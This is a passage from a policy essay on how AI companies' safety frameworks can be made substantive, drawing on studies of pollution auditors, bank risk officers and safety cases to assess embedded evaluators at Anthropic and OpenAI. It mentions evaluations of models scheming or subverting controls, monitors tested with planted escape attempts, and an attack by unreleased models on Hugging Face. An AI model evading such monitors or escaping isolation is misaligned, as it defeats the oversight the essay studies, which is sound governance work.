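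Under the pollution rules, plants had to report their releases every year, so both managers and Bennear could see whether the plans were working. AI rules lack this advantage, but a regulator can partly make up for it by asking for intermediate results along with the plan, such as the share of a company's traffic that passes through a filter or the number of planted faults its reviewers find. These figures don't measure the outcome itself, and a company may learn to improve them without improving safety, but they are harder to produce through paperwork alone.

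### When firms keep their promises

A firm may also carry out a promise properly if it knows it is being watched. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency reduced penalties for firms that looked for their own violations, reported them promptly and fixed them. A plant that used this policy was in effect committing to monitor itself. Short and Toffel examined which of these plants then complied better with the law and which had only made a gesture.

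Plants were more likely to follow through on a commitment when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Regular inspection makes it hard for a firm to pretend to comply, and a manager who knows that competitors are inspected too has less reason to fear that complying will put the firm at a disadvantage. A firm that makes a promise only to escape a particular threat may lose interest once the threat has passed.

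Plants with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through, so self-regulation worked least well at the plants that most needed it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on firms' own sense of obligation but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement". Regulators don't choose at random which plants to watch, so other differences between plants may explain part of the result.

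*Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005), a study of Chinese firms, suggests that customers can provide some of the same pressure. The firms were certified under management standards from ISO, the international standards body, but they chose how far to comply. Their choice depended on what their customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them, what penalties the firms expected and their own abilities. A buyer could therefore learn rather little from the certificate alone.

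Both studies suggest that the same AI framework could be symbolic under one regulator and substantive under another. The White House accord covers several major competitors, which should help, but it creates no government inspectors. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand information and examine models. If Short and Toffel's result carries over, companies should follow their European commitments more closely than similar promises in America. But an inspector of AI companies would mostly compare their practice with their policies, whereas an air pollution inspector can compare a plant's emissions with a legal limit.

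### Testing a company against its own framework

No regulator appears to have penalised an AI company yet for breaking its own safety framework, but the rules are too new for this to mean much. California's law has been in force for less than a year, the European Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, and New York's law has not taken effect.

The closest thing to a test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had decided to treat the model as highly capable at hacking. The Midas Project said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against such a model acting on aims of its own, and that the company had released it without them. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards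 only if a model could also work independently over long periods, and it did not think this one could.

The dispute depended on an ambiguous passage that OpenAI had written. A court that accepted any reasonable reading the company offered would be deferring much as the judges in Edelman's study did. If a court read every ambiguous passage against the company, developers would have a reason to write less. The best response would be for a regulator to ask OpenAI to clarify the passage before the next release and explain how it had established that the model lacked the ability in question.

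Anthropic itself found and disclosed that filters had been missing for eleven months. Large fines for all such lapses would discourage companies from looking for them. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for violations that firms find, report and fix, and a similar policy would suit these cases. It would work only if the regulator could also find some of the lapses that companies don't report, since otherwise a company would have little to lose by staying silent.

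## How outside examiners are paid, what they see and what they may publish

An outside examiner can find lapses that a company has missed or kept quiet, but only if the examiner can see them and has a reason to report them. The best evidence on how to give examiners that reason comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

From 1996, plants with high pollution potential in the state of Gujarat had to send the regulator an outside auditor's report every year. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured what came out of the pipes and chimneys. The safeguards were strict on paper. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

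*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audit results unreliable. Plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, could cost around 40,000. Some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator assumed this and did little more than glance at the reports as a formality.

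The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants, assigned each one an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. The fee normally covered the cost of the work. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the researchers also tied the fee to accuracy, paying the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

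If each visit has a 20% chance of a repeat check, an auditor who invents the readings on ten visits has an 89% chance of being checked at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they probably looked more believable. Auditors working under the new rules were 23 percentage points less likely to make a false report, a fall of about 80%. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the usual spread between readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and those plants now had reason to think it would find out how much they polluted.

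Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. These firms reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't paying them, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest people. About 30% of plants in each group filed no report in the first year, so the honesty results don't cover them. But the researchers measured pollution themselves at most plants about six months after the last audits, including plants that had filed nothing.

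The experiment cannot show which of the changes mattered, because every chosen plant got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If only the fee rose, a plant could still bribe its auditor. Checks alone would be weak if plants still chose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor business. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the work. The researchers also have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. An AI company that adopts only one part, for example by using evaluators who take no fee, can't assume it will get the same result.

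A bigger difference is that two laboratories can measure emissions from the same chimney and compare numbers, whereas much of an AI risk assessment is judgement. Two competent teams could honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

### Inspectors and fellow operators

Government inspectors have a simpler kind of independence, because the firm neither picks nor pays them. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the safety regulator had randomly picked for inspection with 409 similar ones that it could have picked but didn't. Levine (2012) told a committee of Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. He and his colleagues found no harm to the firms' sales, credit ratings, employment or chances of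 survival.

The study compares inspection with no inspection, so it can't show how much of the benefit depended on who employed the inspector. It also counts ordinary injuries, which are weak evidence about rare disasters, as they were at Texas City.

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and grade the plant. The grades affect what an operator pays for insurance, and the other operators share the cost of a bad accident. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by its members, covers almost all property insurance for American nuclear utilities, according to Captive International's *AM Best gives Nuclear Electric Insurance Excellent rating* (2019). After large losses,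 it can charge members a further premium of up to ten times the usual amount, according to InsuranceNewsNet. A reviewer from one plant therefore has a financial reason to want the faults at another plant fixed.

INPO has sometimes used this power forcefully. In 1987 the government regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years, and in early 1988 it wrote to the company's board about the failings of its management. The two most senior executives soon left, but the regulator had to shut the plant first. Reviewers who have all worked in the same kind of plant can also overlook the same things, even when they know what to look for. Peer review did not prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where in 2002 workers discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel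 in the reactor's lid. Both INPO's teams and the regulator's inspectors had missed the damage.

The arrangement would be hard to copy at AI companies. Electricity companies mostly served separate regions, so they risked little by letting in a visitor from another plant. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers, and neither would want the other's engineers reading its training code. Both have turned to small outside organisations instead.

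### Embedded evaluators at two companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with nearly the same access to a company's staff, systems or data as an employee. The case for embedding is strongest for dangers that arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Outsiders who only send questions to a model also can't tell whether the company's monitors cover every internal use of it.

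In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators this kind of access, and both companies signed the White House accord, which calls for outside auditors or evaluators. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and less freedom to publish.

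OpenAI first set out the four areas and seven principles it wanted for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before publication. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had chosen Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. Three of the projects differed considerably in what "embedded" meant.

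| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks, August to October | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Question | How much is AI speeding up the company's research? | Do models try to subvert controls, and would anyone notice? | How well do the company's tests detect behaviour such as deception? |
| Access | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Selected models, training records, monitors and staff | A few models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |
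| Limits on publishing | Company may redact non-public information | Company may request redactions and must confirm some staff remarks | Company may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

All three evaluators work at the company's invitation rather than by random assignment. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, although it says it screens them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Payment is less of a problem than it was in Gujarat. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR needed mostly for data analysis. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither the organisation nor its staff will accept payment, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and desks.

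METR has more freedom in its other work at OpenAI, where it will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date and may set its own priorities within that run. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, which makes it a likely source of misbehaviour. METR can sample versions of the model from different stages of training and look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed.

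Goodfire's project resembles consultancy more than inspection. Its researchers will analyse the inner workings of models and help OpenAI debug its training, and their main audience is OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work". He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The work may well make models safer, but outsiders shouldn't count it as independent scrutiny in the way they would an inspection.

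In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said the programme fell far short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. Transluce calls its own access "not comparable" to that. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had not kept the promise but was glad about the projects, which he thought the company had undertaken voluntarily. The projects are pilots, and Transluce expects broader access in a second assessment in early 2027. Whether OpenAI grants that access will be better evidence of its intentions than the scope of the pilots.

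### What the evaluators may publish

Redaction is the obvious way for a company to weaken a report, so the rules on it matter. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a cut simply because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can explain publicly how the missing material affects its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe its own working conditions "meta-transparency". Transluce has a similar right. It will also report what further access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed, which gives OpenAI at least a small reason not to refuse.

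Apollo's terms for conversations with staff are more restrictive. It may not publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. A company has some reason to want this, since an engineer may misremember or speak about something outside their own work. But an engineer may be the only source for the fact that a monitor rarely works, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal but not what the engineer said about the monitor.

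Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That is a serious gap, because unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The board's Safety and Security Committee will still receive the full findings, and Transluce can take complaints about access or redactions directly to it.

Delaying publication can be useful. If an evaluator discovers a prompt that defeats all of a model's safeguards, publishing it immediately would help attackers. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* sensibly promises developers advance notice mainly of flaws that an attacker could soon exploit and that have a feasible technical fix, and treats most troubling behaviour by models as a separate category. A company has a much weaker case for delaying a report that its model misleads users, because those users may want to know while they are still relying on the model.

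### METR's November reports on Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published its results a week later, on 5 November. Most of this work was done before Anthropic announced employee-like access. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

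METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the estimate at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than theirs.

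METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but warned that other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. AI's share is the hardest part of the finding for outsiders to judge, because it depends on how much work AI saves inside the company.

The reports also let METR compare Anthropic's public claims with its internal ones. In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that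 one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

The data were too uncertain for anyone to tell 1.97 from 2. The difference mattered only because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at double the normal rate of progress. The case somewhat resembles Gujarat, where false readings clustered just below the limit. But the researchers there had many readings and checked them against independent measurements, while a single estimate just under a threshold could easily be honest. Anthropic also gave METR the document that contained its doubts. The public sentence can fairly be called misleadingly firm. The omission affected where Anthropic appeared to stand relative to the threshold more than it affected the danger, since METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

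In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) judged that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR could make these criticisms by studying the argument, but it needed the extra access to compare a public statement with the private version and find that the public one was firmer.

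Readers could see little of the evidence in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions freely, disclose that redactions existed and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

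Anthropic's reason is plausible. If its methods do double the pace of research, publishing them would help rivals do the same, and anyone worried about the speed of AI development has reason to hesitate before demanding it. But the methods are also valuable trade secrets, which Anthropic would want to redact even if it cared only about profit, so the redactions are little evidence of its motives.

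They do limit how far the conclusion can be relied on. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. A second opinion would be useful here. The Gujarat experiment suggests that one could be obtained without publishing anything, by having a second team, under the same duty of confidentiality, re-examine a random sample of METR's judgements. Somebody other than Anthropic's managers would have to choose the team. One candidate is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can already request outside reviews of risk reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and urged it to do so next time.

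### Too few evaluators, and borrowed questions

A second team might be hard to find. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the study area in the first year, enough to make random assignment meaningful. But only a handful of organisations can judge a frontier model's training, and the same ones keep appearing. According to METR's *Updates*, in 2026 METR tested internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI, evaluated models from both companies before release and reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. If METR tends to miss a certain kind of problem, both companies' outside reviews may miss it too.

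Money is becoming less of a constraint, at least for METR, which raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. That also makes it easier for METR to turn down companies' fees. Secrecy may be a harder constraint. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models earlier in the year and later probed its public systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company can legitimately ask whether a small nonprofit can protect its secrets, but it could also use that question for years as an excuse to limit what examiners see.

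An evaluator who takes no fee can still depend on the company for access. Researchers want to study the most advanced models, and an organisation that can't do so loses much of its purpose. Transluce will write its first report while hoping for better access in the second, like an auditor who wants to be rehired. Apollo Research helped OpenAI stress-test its training against scheming and will now examine whether OpenAI's models scheme. Its earlier work makes it better at the job but also gives it a small stake in the answer. METR's record is somewhat reassuring, because it criticised Anthropic's February report in May and by August its staff were working inside the company. But one company's tolerance of criticism in one year doesn't make an evaluator's position secure. A fixed contract for several years that let the company withdraw access only for stated reasons would protect it more.

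Outside examiners can also inherit the company's view of what needs examining. Transluce will assess OpenAI's existing alignment tests, and Apollo Research will test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert controls. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defends building assessments around a developer's safety claims. A specific claim can turn out to be false, and a company that has made one cannot easily retreat into generalities, but a company makes no claims about dangers it has not thought of. In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator set the list of pollutants. METR's freedom to follow its own leads within one of OpenAI's training runs partly remedies this, but OpenAI still chose the project's terms, which would not cover a problem in another run.

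Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on decisions. The Indian plants reduced their pollution because a regulator could fine them, close them or cut off their electricity. No embedded evaluator at an AI company has comparable powers. METR's report left Anthropic's managers to decide what the acceleration meant for their plans, and Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a board committee that can delay a release but doesn't have to.

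## Responsibility, authority and learning inside the company

An outside examiner can tell a company that a safeguard isn't working, but people inside have to find a better one and get their colleagues to use it. Researchers have studied what helps people do this at mining companies, banks and ordinary American workplaces, and what helps in teams of AI agents. None studied the staff of an AI safety programme, so their results need some adapting to apply there.

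### Programmes that changed from place to place

Wijen thought that strict outside rules could stop a company from achieving the purpose of its own policies. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) examines what companies can do about this themselves. It compares two mining companies, a water utility and a tobacco company, all multinationals given false names, using 81 interviews and 70 reports, articles and web pages.

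They identified 13 social or environmental programmes that a company had carried out and whose results they could judge. A programme counted as a success if both the managers and the intended beneficiaries thought it had achieved its aim. In three cases only the managers thought so, and the researchers counted these as failures because managers tend to be optimistic about their own programmes. Five of the seven programmes at SouthMining and WaterCo succeeded, compared with one of the six at NorthMining and TobaCo.

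Managers at the more successful companies learned about local conditions and adapted their programmes to them. SouthMining consulted local communities about its HIV programme and offered treatment to employees. Within three years about 86% of its HIV-positive employees had registered and nearly half had begun therapy. The company tracked these figures closely and so learned more about what was working.

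NorthMining and TobaCo collected information mainly at headquarters and spread the same standards everywhere. NorthMining partnered with the local authorities near one of its mines to make the surrounding communities richer. The company paid its taxes and obeyed the law, so an audit of the payments would have found nothing wrong, but the authorities were corrupt and most of the money left the region. Residents occupied the mine, the government sent troops, and many people died. NorthMining's head of legal affairs said the company should have been "a bit cleverer".

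The companies also differed in how interviewees described the benefits of social programmes. At SouthMining and WaterCo, 12 of 45 interviewees volunteered that the programmes increased profits, and 4 said they reduced risks to the company. At the other two companies, none of the 36 interviewees mentioned profits and 17 mentioned risks. Athanasopoulou and colleagues think that managers who take the eventual benefit for granted don't have to prove that each programme pays, and so have time to ask whether it works. An AI safety team that must justify every project by the embarrassment it prevents would have less time to ask that.

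Adaptive work is harder for outsiders to check. A rating agency can easily see whether fifty sites follow the same procedure, but it needs local knowledge to tell whether fifty different procedures are sensible. The researchers suggest asking who gathered the information, who has the authority to change the practice, and what the company learned from its failures. An examiner at an AI company could ask for an example of a test that staff abandoned because they learned nothing from it, and then check what replaced it. The researchers accept, though, that consistent safety measures can reduce pollution accidents.

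The sample is only four companies, and if the six successes had fallen at random among the 13 programmes, SouthMining and WaterCo would have had at least five of them about 8% of the time. The programmes also differed in difficulty. TobaCo aimed to end child labour on other people's farms, which is harder than treating one's own employees. The researchers noticed the importance of local knowledge only after finishing the interviews, and they could not rule out differences in outside pressure. The exceptions fit their explanation, though. SouthMining set up a whistleblowing scheme to make its mines safer without learning much about conditions there, and its managers were more satisfied with the scheme than the miners were.

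### Risk officers at American banks

People who know what is wrong also need the power to change it. Banks are a useful comparison because their traders can earn large bonuses from risks that rarely go wrong, and their risk managers are supposed to restrain them. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied 72 listed American bank groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007.

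They scored each bank on six facts. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience and whether the committee met more often than average. They measured danger by tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 or 13 days).

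Banks that scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had 10.6% lower tail risk in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans. Between 1995 and 2010, the same difference in score was associated with 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk, depending on the method. The average bank lost 4.7% on its worst days, so even a 13.2% reduction would only lower that loss to about 4.1%.

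A cautious bank may appoint a powerful risk officer and take fewer risks without the officer causing the caution. Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of lasting differences in culture, and the association remained. But a bank whose attitude changes may strengthen its controls and reduce its risks at the same time. Further tests suggested that such changes could not explain the whole result, though the researchers admit that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

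Having a chief risk officer was not enough to protect a bank. Only 40% of the banks had one in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, in the middle of the financial crisis. Bad experience was not enough either, since banks with heavy losses in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk controls than other banks in the following years and did not strengthen them any faster.

The index measures rank and pay better than independence, because it does not record whom the officer reported to or whether they could stop a trade. A risk department can also give in to pressure while keeping its rank. Kroll and colleagues recount that Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff ran a test showing that rising interest rates would hurt the bank, and then changed the assumptions in their model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen.

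An AI company could make its head of safety one of its best-paid executives. The banking evidence gives some reason to expect this to help, but it concerns tail risk, which measures losses to a bank's own shareholders. A risk officer who protects shareholders well may do less to protect outsiders, who would suffer most of the harm from an AI catastrophe.

### Which diversity measures came before change

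American employers have tried many ways of making their managers more diverse, which allowed researchers to compare giving somebody responsibility for a goal with telling everyone about it. Edelman's work on discrimination cases showed that judges came to accept employers' procedures as proof of fairness, but it did not show whether the procedures achieved anything. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) examined the results of seven common measures at 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002. It combined the annual staff figures that employers gave the government with a survey of when each workplace introduced each measure.

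Some measures made a person or group responsible for progress. A diversity committee, for example, brought together people from different departments to look for causes, propose remedies and monitor the figures. Other measures tried to change managers' attitudes through training or by including diversity in their performance reviews. Still others helped women and minorities meet colleagues and find mentors.

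| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | no clear change | +4% |
| Diversity training | no clear change | −7% | no clear change |
| Diversity in managers' reviews | +6% | no clear change | −8% |
| Networking | +8% | no clear change | −9% |
| Mentoring | no clear change | +24% | no clear change |

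The figures are changes in the odds that a manager belonged to a given group, which makes the gains look larger than they were. In the average workplace that set up a committee, the estimated share of managers who were black women rose from 1.4% to 1.8%. But committees and diversity staff were the only measures followed by gains for all three groups. Some of the other measures also worked better once somebody was responsible. Training was associated with gains for white women, and mentoring with gains for black women, only at workplaces that also had a committee, diversity staff or an affirmative action plan.

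Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with its own past and allowed for national changes from year to year. This leaves the same doubt about cause as in the bank study, because a new chief executive might appoint a committee and also promote more women, and the promotions would then look like the committee's effect. The government figures also put nearly every manager above front-line supervisors into one category, so they cannot show who reached the top.

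The committees could count the managers every year to see whether their efforts were working, but an AI safety team cannot judge its work by counting catastrophes each year. Someone who is given the job without a way to measure progress might keep looking for one, or might settle for completing the paperwork.

### A safety lead in teams of AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea in a randomised experiment with AI agents in place of employees. Single agents and teams of nine, all running on the same model, worked on software tasks. In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

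The instructions set two goals that no program could meet together. It had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 of them. That would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if nobody else was treated, while the $1,000 budget would cover treatment for only 14. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept.

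With three of the five models, ordinary teams caught a share of cases 35 to 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. Agents in a team each kept to their own part of the job, and were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice.

The researchers then changed how the teams worked. In some, the manager made one coding agent the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to edit anyone's code. In others, the manager wrote a document setting out what a safe system required and shared it with everybody.

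| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team (percentage points) | Share of that gain explained by testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it | Gain on a second task, recommending news (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 (no clear effect) |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |

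The safety lead made the team more likely to test the program, notice harm and try to fix it. The document did not change how often agents tested the program or found problems, but it improved the results, apparently by making each agent more cautious in its own part. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having the agents review one another's work.

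The evidence that testing explains the results comes mostly from the sepsis task. In the second task, agents recommended news articles and had to trade off views against misinformation. There, the lead alone had no clear effect, and the agents' testing explained little of the difference between arrangements. The researchers randomly assigned the arrangements, but not the agents' behaviour. They used another AI model to classify that behaviour from transcripts, and told it beforehand how badly each program had done. All five models came from Anthropic's Claude family.

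Very little of this may transfer to people. The safety lead got its authority from an instruction, and the other agents had no bonuses, careers or rival loyalties that might have made them resist. Human safety staff usually struggle for that authority. The result agrees with the one on diversity committees but adds little evidence about human teams. It is more useful to AI companies that give safety research to teams of agents. These companies should not assume that a model will be as careful in a team as it is alone.

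### Safety cases and the Nimrod

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The format is meant to make explicit how a safeguard is supposed to achieve its purpose.

Suppose a company wants a new model to attempt hacking exercises. It claims that the model cannot affect any computer outside the test environment. It argues that the model would need a network connection to do so, that the environment has none, and that a monitor would block any attempt to use a connection left open by mistake. Its evidence is a record of an engineer trying and failing to reach the internet from inside the environment that day, and the monitor's results on planted escape attempts.

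Critics can now challenge each step of the safety case. The engineer may have tested a different setup from the one an outside partner will use, or one error might disable both the isolation and the monitor. Before Anthropic's incidents in 2026, a safety case that relied on a partner's assurance that the exercises were offline would have looked complete but been wrong.

Kroll and colleagues point out that a company can name who makes each claim, who challenges it and who settles the dispute. They also warn that appointing an official critic may achieve little. In experiments, a devil's advocate has had limited effect when the rest of the group sees the objections as a formality. A real critic needs access to the facts, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

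The best-known failure of a safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe, a danger that had existed in the design for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case that should have identified this danger.

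Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer the government asked to investigate, reported in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case had become a paperwork exercise. Nearly everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about thirty years, so they set out to document its safety rather than look for dangers. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and did not make clear to the Ministry of Defence how many there were. The ministry's team accepted the work, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved it without checking it properly.

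Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to remind their writers what to look for. He wanted them to be short and easy to understand, and he wanted the people who operate the aircraft to help write them instead of leaving the job to contractors. These lessons from one accident are sensible but untested, and a shorter document can still omit a danger.

Two other precautions address the Nimrod's problems more directly. A company could forbid an activity until every open hazard is resolved or a named executive has accepted it in writing. That rule would have been hard to overlook with 40% of the Nimrod's list unfinished. The company could also hold a premortem, in which a team imagines that the project has already failed and works out why. Kroll and colleagues recommend this because it lets people voice doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves. A team that imagined a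 Nimrod destroyed by fire would have had to ask where the fuel and the heat came from.

### A design for one hazard

The same hacking exercises can show how these ideas might fit together. The hazard is that a model under test damages a computer belonging to someone outside the company. The numbers in this design are illustrative.

| Element | What the company would write down |
|---|---|
| Named owner | One senior engineer is responsible for isolation in every hacking exercise, including those that partners run, and may change any test setup. |
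| Power to delay | No exercise starts without the owner's approval, and the owner can stop one at any time. Only the chief executive can overrule this, in writing, with a copy to the board the same day. |
| Account of how the work lowers the risk | Isolation keeps the model away from real computers. If isolation fails, a monitor blocks the model's commands before they run and alerts a person. |
| Result that would show it does not | The model reaches any outside computer, or the monitor misses more than 1 of 300 varied, planted escape attempts. Either result stops all exercises. |
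| Review date | 90 days after approval, or earlier if the model, monitor or partner changes. Approval lapses if nobody has done the review. |

Naming an owner is best supported by the evidence, which comes from the diversity measures and, much more weakly, from the safety lead in teams of AI agents. The owner also needs the freedom to change a setup that doesn't work, as local managers had at SouthMining. The owner should not report to the manager whose exercises they can stop. OpenAI's merger of safety and research raised the same problem.

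The bank study offers indirect support for the power to delay, since it found lower risk where risk officers had higher rank and pay. The error budget used at large internet companies is a closer precedent. Managers decide in advance how much a service may fail, and engineers can hold back new features once it reaches that limit. For example, a service that promises to work 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Kroll and colleagues note that leaders can usually overrule the engineers, but that doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. Outages are frequent and easy to measure, however, so it is uncertain whether the method would work as well for rare disasters. The method should be easier to use on a hacking exercise than on a product launch, because stopping an exercise for a week costs far less and creates less pressure to find that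 everything is fine.

The written account should be short enough for the people who run the exercises to correct it. Such a document can be worthless if its writers start by assuming safety, as happened with the Nimrod. It is more likely to help if the owner uses it to choose tests and changes it when a test fails. The more successful companies did roughly this with their social programmes, though nobody has tested the approach on AI safety work.

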